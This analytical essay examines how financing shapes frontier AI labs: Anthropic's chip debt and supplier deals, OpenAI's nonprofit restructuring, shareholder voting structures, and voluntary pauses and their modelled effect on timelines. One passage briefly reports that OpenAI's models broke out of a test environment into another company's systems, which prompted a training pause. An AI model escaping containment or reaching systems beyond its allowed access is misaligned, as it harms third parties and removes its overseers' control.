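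Work against an opponent is different because the tools must keep up with the opponent's. A government protecting hospitals from hackers, for example, can't rely on last year's model if the hackers have better tools. Long scientific projects may also benefit from the best available model, because there is no obvious point at which further ability stops being useful.

Supervising frontier AI requires access to the newest models but not the ability to build them, since evaluators can test a company's model on the company's own chips. But public researchers who want to invent safer ways to train frontier models may sometimes need a great deal of compute themselves. The comparison of LSTMs and transformers by Gundlach and colleagues suggests that small experiments can be a poor guide to how a method performs at scale.

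When developers can catch up cheaply, some dangers also become harder to control. Some harmful abilities, such as guiding a novice through key steps in making a biological weapon, may do most of their damage once a model passes a certain threshold. Fogelson and colleagues warn that developers with small budgets may eventually reach such thresholds too. Rules that bind only a few rich companies would then delay the danger without removing it. Governments could use the delay to strengthen their defences, but if costs fall enough for a ministry to build its own model, many other people could build one too.

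## What investors, lenders and customers get in return for their money

The leading companies keep raising their budgets, so they need more and more outside money. The third premise of the capital argument is that the people who supply this money expect a return, and the fourth is that developers must therefore build what sells. But a return need not include a say over the product. A bank that lends to a newspaper earns interest but has no influence over the headlines. Whether investors, lenders or customers can influence what a company builds depends on what each can demand and what each can do when the company disappoints them.

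| Source of money | What its supplier can demand | What the supplier can do if disappointed |
|---|---|---|
| Profit from the company's other businesses | Little, since managers already hold the money | Shareholders can sell their shares |
| New shares | Part of any future profit, and votes if the shares carry them | Sell, or refuse to buy the next issue |
| Debt | Fixed payments on fixed dates | Take the assets that secure the loan |
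| Support from suppliers | Purchases of the supplier's own products, often with interest or shares as well | Hold back chips or the next instalment |
| Customers | A product worth its price | Stop buying, often without notice |

Retained profit leaves managers the most freedom. Google and Meta paid for much of their AI work with profits from advertising, but this source is running short. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that capital expenditure at Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, Oracle and Google's parent company, Alphabet, would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of that year. A company that spends more than its operations bring in has to use savings, borrow or sell shares.

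Shareholders do not always want a company to spend faster. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (Gertz and Kilcrease, 2026), a paper for the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that the largest cloud companies' share prices fell early in 2026 because the companies planned $660 billion of capital expenditure, more than investors had expected.

### Borrowing for a gigawatt of chips

Anthropic had no older business to draw on. In November 2025, when its annualized revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) was below $9 billion, it announced a plan to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind the plan. The largest part is $34.5 billion for more than one gigawatt of TPUs, AI chips that Google develops with Broadcom.

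1. Anthropic promises to lease the chips for five years.
2. A separate company, AI XPV Platform, borrows the money, buys the racks of chips and owns them. Funds managed by the investment firm Apollo lead the lenders, alongside Blackstone and several global banks.
3. The lenders release the money in about 16 stages over a little more than a year, as the racks arrive. The debt therefore stays roughly in line with the equipment that secures it.
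4. Anthropic pays rent to the separate company, which uses it to pay interest and repay the debt.
5. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks. It then covers what most of the lenders are still owed, up to a reported maximum of $29 billion.

Broadcom's backstop, a third party's commitment to cover part of a lender's loss, applies to $30 billion of the debt. The separate company makes the backstop easier to price because lenders and Broadcom can see exactly which chips and payments they are relying on.

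The debt comes in three classes. Class A1 is $6 billion and pays one percentage point more than US Treasury bonds. Class A2 is $24 billion and pays 5.75 per cent. Class B is $4.5 billion and pays 8.5 per cent, because Broadcom doesn't cover its holders' losses and they are repaid only after the other two classes. If Anthropic defaulted while owing $20 billion on the A classes and $3 billion on class B, and the racks sold for $12 billion, the A lenders would take all of it, Broadcom would pay them another $8 billion, and the B lenders would get nothing. If the racks sold for $22 billion, Broadcom would pay nothing and the B lenders would recover $2 billion.

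The data centres are financed in a similar way. Five project companies borrowed about $15.2 billion to build data centres that Fluidstack, a cloud company, will rent and operate for Anthropic. Google has promised to cover part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying. At one site, Lake Mariner, lenders charge 7.75 per cent interest despite this promise, and Google received the right to acquire shares in the developer in return for its support.

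### How expected revenue becomes necessary revenue

To estimate roughly what this debt requires of Anthropic, suppose the separate company had drawn the whole $34.5 billion at once and had to repay it in five equal yearly instalments, with Treasury yields at 4 per cent. The yearly payment on a loan of *P* at interest rate *r* over *n* years is *P* × *r* / (1 − (1 + *r*)^−*n*). For class A2, a $24 billion loan at 5.75 per cent, that is 24 × 0.0575 / (1 − 1.0575^−5), or $5.66 billion.

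| Class | Amount borrowed | Interest rate | Yearly payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6.0 billion | 5% | $1.39 billion |
| A2 | $24.0 billion | 5.75% | $5.66 billion |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | $1.14 billion |
| Total | $34.5 billion | | $8.19 billion |

When Anthropic announced the plan, payments of roughly $8 billion a year would have taken more than 90 per cent of its revenue. By May 2026 its annualized revenue had passed $47 billion, so the same payments would have taken about 17 per cent. At the third-quarter 2026 rate of $17.0 billion a quarter, they would take 12 per cent.

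Payments start lower in practice because the money arrives in stages, so Anthropic never had to pay the full amount out of its 2025 revenue. The rent may also include a margin for the company that owns the chips, or cover only part of the debt, with the rest repaid by selling the racks later. But the calculation leaves out electricity, staff and buildings. If all five data centre projects borrowed at Lake Mariner's rate and repaid over ten years, the length of its initial lease, the buildings would add about $2.2 billion a year. The total would then be more than everything Anthropic was earning when it announced the plan.

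The lenders were therefore relying on customers who had not yet bought anything. Broadcom's backstop lowered the cost of borrowing, but it alone did not make the loans possible, since the B lenders took the risk without one. If every lender had charged 8.5 per cent, the yearly payments would have been about $8.8 billion, only $0.6 billion more. It is unclear whether anyone would have lent the whole sum on those terms.

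Fixed payments make a delay more dangerous for a company. Suppose the laboratory whose safety staff want six months to fix a model that helps cybercriminals expects $20 billion of revenue next year and has $9 billion of costs besides its chips. The delay would reduce revenue to $15 billion. If shareholders have already paid for the chips, the laboratory's surplus would fall from $11 billion to $6 billion, which would disappoint them, but it could still pay its bills. If it borrowed for the chips and owes $8 billion a year, it needs $17 billion of the expected $20 billion to cover its costs and debt payments. The delay would then turn a $3 billion surplus into a $2 billion shortfall, which the directors would have to cover from savings or new investors to avoid default.

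Anthropic wrote in its prospectus, the document it published before selling shares to the public, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly". Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, notes that many of Anthropic's customers can reduce their usage or leave with little or no notice. In June 2026, its customers had contracted for only about $10.8 billion of future services. Anthropic's own commitments are much firmer. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, lists minimum payments of $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft, its three main cloud suppliers. Anthropic owes this money as the suppliers deliver the capacity, whether or not it uses it. The minimums are about 26 times what its customers had contracted to spend, although they also cover a longer period.

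This is good evidence for the fourth premise's claim about pace. But Anthropic chose to make these commitments. The $8 billion a year that would have consumed almost all its revenue in 2025 is now a modest expense, and the company could have kept that margin so that it was free to delay products, but it signed larger contracts instead. According to Axios' *AI's compute wars*, Amodei said there was "no hedge on earth" against buying too much compute, and signalled that he would rather lose some customers for a time than buy too much. A company that buys less compute than its rivals risks falling behind, but it can also withstand more surprises.

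### What customers have changed

Lenders care whether a company pays its rent, and revenue from a coding assistant or a companion chatbot can cover it equally well. Customers have more influence than lenders over which of the two the company builds.

Gertz and Kilcrease divide AI companies' possible markets into businesses, consumers, governments and the companies' own uses, such as choosing advertisements or developing the next model. Anthropic's main market is businesses, and in the first half of 2026 about 80 per cent of its $16.28 billion in revenue came from business customers who paid by usage. Businesses mostly want help with writing software and office tasks such as technical support, so Anthropic has strong reasons to train models for this work.

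With Claude Code, though, demand selected among experiments that Anthropic's staff had already chosen to run. The success of this coding agent (an AI system that writes and tests software over many steps) apparently surprised the company. Its developers made something they thought might be useful, customers bought far more of it than expected, and further investment followed. Sora, OpenAI's app for making AI-generated videos, was popular at first, but OpenAI ended it because it cost more in compute than it could earn from users.

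A company's incentives depend on how its customers pay as well as on what they want. Suppose a conversation with a chatbot costs one cent to run. A subscriber pays the same monthly fee however long they talk, so the company loses a cent on each extra conversation. If an advertiser pays three cents for each conversation, the company makes two cents in profit on every extra one. The company therefore benefits from satisfying subscribers enough that they renew, but with advertising it benefits from keeping people talking. A business that pays by usage spends more as its agents do more work, which gives the developer a reason to build agents that can work for hours.

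OpenAI has an incentive to sell advertising because most ChatGPT users pay nothing and each of them costs money to serve. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called advertisements a last resort in 2024, but in February 2026 the company began testing them in ChatGPT for users of the free and cheapest paid versions. Anthropic promised in the same month to keep Claude free of advertisements, which was easier for it because its money comes mostly from businesses.

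Gertz and Kilcrease expect companies to design consumer products to attract as many users and as much engagement as possible, because that is where the revenue comes from. AI companions, which offer users a lasting emotional relationship, are one example. Consumers may also find it hard to judge a product's risks, and may not bear all of them. But companies sometimes give up potential revenue. OpenAI reportedly planned an "adult mode" for ChatGPT, which could have been lucrative judging by the history of home video and the internet, but put it on hold indefinitely in March 2026. Principle could explain that decision, but fear of scandal or lawsuits could explain it equally well, since both would matter to a company that needs investors' confidence.

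Business and government customers tend to be more cautious, so a developer that depends on them has a commercial reason to make its models reliable and secure. Internal use is the hardest market for outsiders to observe. When a laboratory uses its best model to help build the next one, there is no customer to complain about unsafe behaviour.

Customers also compete with researchers for compute. When Anthropic ran short of capacity, paying customers faced usage limits and outages, and a source told Axios that the company scheduled training around peak hours to reduce costs. After Anthropic limited usage at busy times, OpenAI said it would double its own limits. This supports the assumption that customers will leave a company that cannot serve them, or at least that rivals expect them to.

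Even so, most of the compute has gone to research and future models rather than to present customers. In the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for that work and $2.4 billion on serving customers. Revenue was almost seven times the cost of serving customers, which left a large surplus for research. These figures are closer to the simple loop in which customers pay for the next model than to the competition Korinek and Vipra described in 2024, which was so fierce that laboratories might barely cover their running costs. Managers also had room to decide which research to do, although they had to expect later customers to pay for the results.

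### Shareholders who accept few votes

In November 2026 investors bought shares in Anthropic that carried little control, which suggests that they do not insist on directing AI companies. Anthropic (2026) reported that its initial public offering closed with 1.127 billion shares sold at $83 each, or about $93.5 billion in total. The company had estimated a price between $70 and $78. AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026) put the company's value at $1.5 trillion, and Revell (2026), in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*, described strong demand for the largest offering ever.

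The buyers got very little power. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a trust generally elects most of the directors, and the founders hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on other matters. The company's business partners own most of the non-voting shares. The directors must also balance shareholders' financial interests against a public purpose. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had suggested in June that this duty could lead some investors to pay less.

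Investors may have placed some value on control despite the high price they paid. Nobody knows what they would have paid for the same company with ordinary voting rights, and there are few leading AI laboratories to choose from. Investors may also have thought they did not need votes. A company that owes hundreds of billions of dollars for compute has to pursue revenue whoever elects its directors, and founders who own shares gain when the share price rises.

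Investors have also been patient about profits. In 2019 Altman said that OpenAI had "no current plans to make revenue", and Microsoft invested $1 billion that year anyway. Anthropic's documents for investors projected no profit before 2028, and OpenAI's projected none before 2030. This suggests that investors will wait for profits, at least while sales are growing quickly. It is weaker evidence of how they would treat a laboratory whose sales stopped growing because it had decided to be careful.

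Shareholders without votes can still sell their shares. A lower share price does not force a company to change course, but it makes raising money more expensive. A company worth $1.5 trillion can raise $50 billion by giving new investors about 3 per cent of its shares. If its value halves, it must give them about 6 per cent. Staff paid partly in shares may also leave. This pressure can encourage companies to restrain their spending. Axios cites a Bloomberg report that OpenAI's heavy spending on compute had reduced demand for its shares, while Anthropic had shown more discipline.

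The evidence therefore suggests that shareholders do not simply give orders. They may still have a weaker influence through price, which matters most when a company needs to raise money again soon. If Anthropic had little debt and few commitments, $93.5 billion from shareholders with weak votes might have let its managers act independently for several years. Under its present contracts, much of that money will help pay for compute, and the company will need customers or new investors afterwards.

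### Suppliers that lend, invest and compete

A supplier can profit from a loan on which an ordinary lender would lose money. Suppose a chip company spends $4 billion making chips, sells them to a laboratory for $10 billion and lends it the whole price. If the laboratory repays only $6 billion, an independent lender would lose $4 billion on the same loan. The chip company gains $2 billion, because the chips cost it only $4 billion to make, provided it could not have sold them to someone else. Such a supplier will take risks that a bank would not, and has a reason to want the laboratory to grow quickly.

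Broadcom's backstop was one example of this. Campbell and Pau, reporting for The Information, described it as a risky way to increase demand for Broadcom's chips, modelled on deals by the much richer Nvidia. Broadcom went further in an agreement that took effect in March 2026. It will accept up to $42 billion of notes, a form of debt, from Anthropic in place of cash for chip rent, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. The notes would cover about a third of a separate five-year lease worth $125.2 billion. They carry 9 per cent interest, or 13 per cent if Anthropic issues them while it is in breach of the agreement. Anthropic adds the interest to the debt each quarter instead of paying it in cash, so $1 billion of notes at 9 per cent would grow to $1.56 billion after five years.

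These generous terms become severe if business goes badly. KSL's *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*, which reprints a Reuters report, says that certain defaults could make much of the rent due immediately and limit Anthropic's use of the notes to pay it.

Google's contract can make $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic depend on revenue targets, which the published version does not disclose. Amazon's funding depends on the delivery of chip capacity, and its stake cannot exceed 12 per cent. Amazon's filings show that $8 billion of its earlier loans are converting into non-voting shares, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* by capefearadvisors. Both companies can reward Anthropic for growing without electing a director. But a revenue target does not specify a product, so Anthropic could meet it with a coding agent or a medical assistant.

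Some researchers think cloud companies have had much more detailed control than this. Common Wealth's *Dynamics of Corporate Governance Beyond Ownership in AI* argues that they can direct a start-up without owning it, by providing part of their investment as credits for their own cloud services and by getting early access to its research. In its main example, it says Microsoft pushed OpenAI to stop developing more advanced language models for a while and build an application on an existing one, which resulted in ChatGPT. If so, a funder changed what a leading laboratory built and when. But OpenAI's managers had their own reasons to want a popular application, so Microsoft's push may have been only one cause.

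Common Wealth also describes small companies that build everything on one provider's cloud and have no realistic way to leave. A frontier laboratory has more choice. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that Anthropic has written software that assigns work to several kinds of chip across different clouds, and that it plans to lease more data centre capacity outside them. Anthropic has reason to limit its dependence on Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which sell it compute, own part of it, buy its models and compete with it. In a shortage they might serve their own AI products first, and they can learn about Anthropic's plans from the compute it orders.

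Anthropic's contract with SpaceX shows how much power a supplier can keep. InterCapital, an investment firm, reports that Anthropic agreed in 2026 to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for compute until May 2029, and that either side can leave with 90 days' notice. This lets Anthropic stop paying if demand falls, but it also lets SpaceX, which owns a rival laboratory, SpaceXAI, take back the capacity. SpaceX would lose $15 billion a year in revenue by doing so, which probably protects Anthropic better than the contract does.

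A laboratory with several competing suppliers is more independent than one with a single dominant partner, but it has no more reason to slow down, because chip and cloud companies all earn more when it uses more compute. Broadcom (2026) presented the Anthropic financing as the start of a platform meant to support more than 20 gigawatts of capacity for leading laboratories by 2028.

### Circular finance

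Sales are a poorer measure of demand when suppliers fund their customers' purchases. If a chip company invests $10 billion in a laboratory and the laboratory spends it on that company's chips, the chip company reports $10 billion of sales although no user has bought anything. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst describes Nvidia supporting large amounts of OpenAI's debt in return for purchases of its chips. Under the capital argument, developers learn what customers want through the capital they receive. In circular deals, some of that capital reflects suppliers' wish to sell more chips.

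Anthropic's billions in revenue from businesses show that demand exists, but it is unclear whether demand will grow enough to pay for the capacity on order. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that stress in one area was increasingly likely to spread to another. The Bank had already seen repeated swings in investors' expectations of AI companies' earnings, though the British financial system had withstood them.

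AI financing is large enough to matter outside the industry. *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (Morningstar, 2026) gives the Bank of England's estimate that the largest cloud companies will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, about 8 per cent of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* (Faisal, 2026) reports a total exposure of just over $4 trillion for six companies. That figure combines their existing debt with leases, purchase commitments and guarantees, and is not a forecast of losses.

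A backstop protects lenders well when one laboratory is in trouble, but it is less reliable when the whole industry is. Suppose businesses cut their AI budgets and Anthropic could no longer pay its rent. Under the Anthropic financing, Broadcom would owe the A lenders money in the same months that it lost orders from Anthropic, which it expects to be its largest compute customer in 2027. Other laboratories would also have chips to spare, so the racks would sell for less and Broadcom would owe more. The B lenders might lose everything, and lenders elsewhere would raise their rates for similar projects.

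Banks, insurers and credit funds now have a stake in continued AI growth, so governments considering strict rules have to think about the financial system as well as jobs and tax revenue. Circular finance therefore strengthens the fifth premise while the boom lasts, but a crash might reverse this. Block argued that investors' threat to withdraw has little force once investment has already collapsed, and governments that had to rescue lenders or keep data centres running could set conditions that the companies would refuse today.

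## Whether nonprofit control and voluntary restraint survive commercial pressure

The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic tried to use their companies' legal structure to keep investors from deciding how they built AI. OpenAI put a charity in charge, and Anthropic gave an independent trust the power to choose most of its directors. Both companies have also promised at times to stop work on a model that became too dangerous. None of these measures needed a new law, so they test how far companies can resist commercial pressure by themselves.

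### A charity that needed billions

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory that did not have to earn a financial return. Its backers, who included Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Amazon's cloud business, pledged $1 billion, but the company later said donors had given a little over $130 million. The donors were entitled to nothing in return, and the nonprofit's board controlled the whole organisation.

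OpenAI says its leaders realised in early 2017 that they would need billions of dollars a year, mainly for compute, and that a charity could not raise that much. Emails that became evidence in Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI show the founders arguing about who would control a for-profit company. Musk wanted to own most of the shares and be chief executive. When the others resisted, he wrote in September 2017 that he would stop funding OpenAI until they firmly committed to keeping it a nonprofit. The court records also include private notes by another founder, Greg Brockman, who worried that such a commitment would turn out to be a lie if they formed a for-profit company three months later. Musk left the board in February 2018. That December he told the others that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it".

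These records support the second premise of the capital argument, that frontier AI costs more than gifts can supply. The people involved agreed on this even though they disagreed bitterly about control. The records also show that a donor can threaten to withdraw support just as an investor can, so a charity free of market demand is still not independent if it relies on one rich person.

### Capped profits and a failed dismissal

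In March 2019 the nonprofit created a subsidiary that could take investors but limited their profits. The first investors could receive up to 100 times what they put in, and anything above the limits would go to the nonprofit. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July and later raised its total commitment to about $13 billion. The subsidiary's operating agreement advised investors to think of their money as something like a donation.

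Microsoft received a licence to OpenAI's technology and became its main supplier of compute. Court records show that Microsoft could also block some major decisions, such as a merger or a change of structure. Microsoft had no seat on the board, and the nonprofit's directors could still dismiss the chief executive and decide when OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence, which Microsoft's licence did not cover.

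On 17 November 2023 the directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and any staff who followed him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Many of them had been about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Within five days Altman had agreed to return, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him were leaving the board. Messages released in Musk's case show Altman discussing candidates for the new board with Microsoft executives.

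One of those directors, Ilya Sutskever, later testified that when executives warned at a meeting that the company might collapse, a fellow director, Helen Toner, answered that letting this happen could be consistent with the mission. The board had the legal power to accept that outcome. But the staff would have continued the same work at Microsoft, which already had the licence and the chips, so closing OpenAI might not have slowed AI development.

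The episode is evidence that legal control means little when the staff and the main supplier can take the work elsewhere. It is a poor test of whether a nonprofit can put safety before profit, because the directors did not accuse Altman of releasing something dangerous. A law firm that reviewed the events for the new board blamed a breakdown of trust and found that worries about safety or the pace of development had not caused the dismissal. The directors also explained their decision badly, and employees without shares might have rebelled too.

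### What the nonprofit gave up in 2025

Investors made their money conditional on OpenAI adopting a new structure. Those who put in $6.6 billion in October 2024 could ask for it back if OpenAI did not reorganise within two years. A $40 billion round led by the Japanese company SoftBank in March 2025 could shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI had not done so by the end of that year.

OpenAI's first restructuring plan would have given the nonprofit shares in the company but ended its control. In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states, the company decided to keep the nonprofit in control. The restructuring, completed in October 2025, removed the limits on profits and made the business a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. The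 nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of the shares, then worth around $130 billion, and Microsoft received about 27 per cent.

Removing those limits could be worth more to investors than it seems. In a simplified example with invented figures, suppose the old rules paid outside holders up to $300 billion before the nonprofit received anything. If OpenAI eventually distributed $1 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $700 billion under the old rules, but its 26 per cent holding now gives it $260 billion. If OpenAI distributed only $200 billion, the nonprofit would have received nothing before and would now get $52 billion. The new terms are better for the nonprofit if total distributions are below about $405 billion, and worse if they are higher. The nonprofit also has a right to extra shares if OpenAI's value rises more than tenfold over 15 years,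 which would make up part of the difference.

The foundation formally kept considerable power. It appoints the company's directors and can remove them. Its safety committee can stop the release of a model, and under the terms agreed with Delaware, directors must set aside shareholders' financial interests when deciding safety questions. However, when the change took effect, every member of the foundation's board except the head of that committee also sat on the company's board, so nearly all the people responsible for supervising the company also helped direct it.

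OpenAI raised a further $122 billion in early 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion. If the foundation bought none of the new shares, its stake would fall from 26 per cent to about 22 per cent, but its right to appoint directors does not depend on the size of its stake. The investors therefore got rid of the profit limits but not the nonprofit. They might have got rid of both if the attorneys general had not intervened, which they could do only because OpenAI had started as a charity. It is less certain that the foundation would stop a profitable release, since its directors know what happened to the board in 2023.

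### A nonprofit that stayed one

The Allen Institute for AI, a laboratory in Seattle that Microsoft's co-founder Paul Allen started in 2014, has remained a nonprofit. It publishes the parameters, training data and code of its Olmo models, which is more than most companies would share with their competitors. Other researchers can use this material to study how a model's training affects its behaviour.

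The institute works far from the frontier. In March 2025 its largest Olmo 2 model scored better on a set of academic tests than GPT-4o mini, a small, cheap model OpenAI had released eight months earlier. OpenAI's best models were well ahead of both. For the largest Olmo 3 model, released that November, the institute used 1,024 H100 chips for about 56 days, which would cost about $2.75 million at $2 an hour per chip. By the end of the year OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.74 million H100s, 1,700 times as many. In 2025 the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia promised the institute $152 million over five years, less than Anthropic now spends on computing in two days.

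The institute can choose its own research because it does not try to lead, which is consistent with the capital argument. This does not prove that a nonprofit could never reach the frontier, because nobody has offered one the tens of billions of dollars a year it would need. The OpenAI Foundation is one of the few charities rich enough to try, but its wealth depends on the success of a commercial laboratory.

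### Who holds the votes at Anthropic

Anthropic took investors from the start and was never a charity. Its founders tried to limit investors' power through several kinds of share. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed in October before selling shares to the public, describes a Long-Term Benefit Trust whose trustees have no financial interest in the company. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that the company also asked its shareholders to approve a special share for its founders.

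| Holder | What it can decide | What it cannot decide |
|---|---|---|
| The trust | Who fills a majority of the seats on the board | Other matters that go to a shareholders' vote |
| The seven founders, through one share with 50.1% of the vote | The remaining directors and most other shareholder votes | Who fills the trust's seats |
| Employees other than the founders | A few limited matters | Ordinary shareholder votes, unless they also own ordinary shares |
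| Public shareholders | The result when most founders cannot agree | Anything the founders agree to oppose |
| Business partners such as Amazon and Google | Almost nothing | Who sits on the board |

The founders' share lapses once the group that holds it has had fewer than three founders for 90 days, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the board will then divide into three groups elected in different years, so a hostile shareholder could not replace every director at once.

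The trust has the strongest formal power, because the directors it appoints could outvote the others and replace the chief executive or order a delay. But Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He expects the founders to run the company for as long as enough of them stay. KSL notes that Anthropic has also used an exemption from stock exchange rules to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee that nominates directors, which listed companies usually leave to independent directors.

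This structure protects the founders from shareholders, but it does not give the public control. Voters cannot choose or remove the trustees. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must consider the people its conduct affects, but under Delaware law only shareholders can sue to enforce that duty. In a listed company, they must also hold a minimum stake, which can be as high as $2 million. A hospital that lost its records because of a badly protected model could not sue to enforce the duty, although it might be able to sue on other grounds.

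The founders also have money at stake. Each owns about 240 million ordinary shares, worth almost $20 billion at the offer price. They have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their holdings, which would leave each with shares worth about $4 billion. The pledge makes greed a less convincing explanation for what they do, but the causes they support will receive more if the share price rises.

Anthropic needs its customers' money to pay for the compute it has ordered, however voting power in the company is arranged, but it can still turn some customers away. In February 2026 it refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, although it risked losing a contract worth up to $200 million. That was less than 2 per cent of Anthropic's annualized revenue at the time, but the government responded by telling all federal agencies to stop using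 Claude, which put more business at risk. A company with many customers can afford to lose one on principle, but a long delay to its main product would affect all of them.

### Promises to pause

In 2023 Anthropic published a policy that linked levels of AI ability to the safeguards each level required. The company promised to pause training if a model was about to reach a level whose safeguards were not ready. In February 2026 it removed that promise. Under the new policy, as TIME described it, Anthropic will delay development if its leaders believe both that it is ahead in the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. The company also promised regular public reports on the risks of its models.

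The new condition limits how long a delay can last. If a company with a three-month lead stops, its rival catches up after three months, and the company can resume. A company in second place never has to stop. If every laboratory adopted the same policy, the leader would pause only until someone caught up, and then all of them could carry on.

Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace. Anthropic raised $30 billion that month, but the timing does not show that investors asked for the change. The change is good evidence for the fourth premise's claim about pace, and it shows how competition can weaken a promise even at a company whose shareholders have little power.

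In July, more than 1,200 staff at several companies made a similar argument in a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". The signers included Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the petition asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing AI development, but did not ask any company to slow down at the time. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that the signers cited "intense competitive pressure" as the reason no laboratory could slow down alone. Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the petition's wording.

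The signatories have experienced the pressure themselves, and employees of rival companies rarely agree in public in such numbers. But signing the petition required no sacrifice, and many of them would lose money if their own company slowed down. The claim that nobody can stop alone also gives everyone an excuse to continue.

OpenAI had just paused training. In July its models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, and Altman said this forced the pause. A company can evidently halt work alone when its own security has failed. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to pause, because businesses may not buy agents from a company that cannot contain them.

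### Six weeks

In September, Amodei (2026) asked more of companies than the petition had, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that they must improve their models more slowly. But Mowshowitz read the October filing as saying that Anthropic would not slow down alone, and as warning that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to use its models to build better ones.

On 30 November, 11 days after its shares began trading, Anthropic announced that it had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. This was a small step, and no other company had to match it. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's parameters from theft and to make its behaviour more reliable. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision and that the delay could grow longer. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the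 release of its next AI model* that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that it also paused the general release of new frontier models.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that in a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. He thinks this is a slight underestimate.

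The difference arises partly because research continues during the delay. If better methods cut the compute a model needs by a factor of four each year, they cut it by about 15 per cent in six weeks. A three-month run that starts six weeks late would then finish only about four weeks late. The idle chips can also run experiments, and engineers can prepare the next model, so later models may lose much less time.

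Both measurements of a delay can be right. A company that is three months ahead of its rival loses half its lead by waiting six weeks, which matters because commercial success depends on its position relative to others. The same delay hardly affects when dangerous AI arrives, because that depends on the progress of the whole field.

Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on more capable ones. Amodei wants a law requiring every company to wait 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested both periods in the AI Futures Project's model. Larsen and Dean, in the same group's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), estimate the effect of limiting the share of compute that companies may use to make their models more capable.

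| Measure | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
| 14-day wait after every new model | About 2 weeks to fully automated AI research | Lifland |
| 14-day wait after every new model | 37 days to superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait after every new model | 126 days to superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
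| 15% limit on compute for capabilities research | About a year to the "intelligence explosion" | Larsen and Dean |

The estimates all come from one group and measure delays to different milestones, so the exact numbers deserve little trust. The ranking of the measures is more believable. A waiting period has a limited effect because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. A limit on research compute slows the research itself, but it would also be the most expensive measure for one company to adopt alone.

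Critics of the capital argument can point out that Anthropic, a newly listed company, delayed its most important project without being ordered to, and that its share price rose. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports a gain of 15.9 per cent that day. The announcement may not have caused all of the gain. In the Korean market report *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승*, 정 (2026) suggests that the decision increased trust in the company, but also that some buyers wanted a bargain after the shares had fallen below their offer price the week before. Other AI companies' shares also rose, with Alphabet up 7.4 per cent.

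Even if investors did welcome the delay, their approval helps the critics less than it seems to, because restraint that raises the share price is consistent with the capital argument. A harder test would be a delay that the company kept to despite investors' opposition. Anthropic's voting structure would make this possible, but the company has not yet had to rely on that protection.

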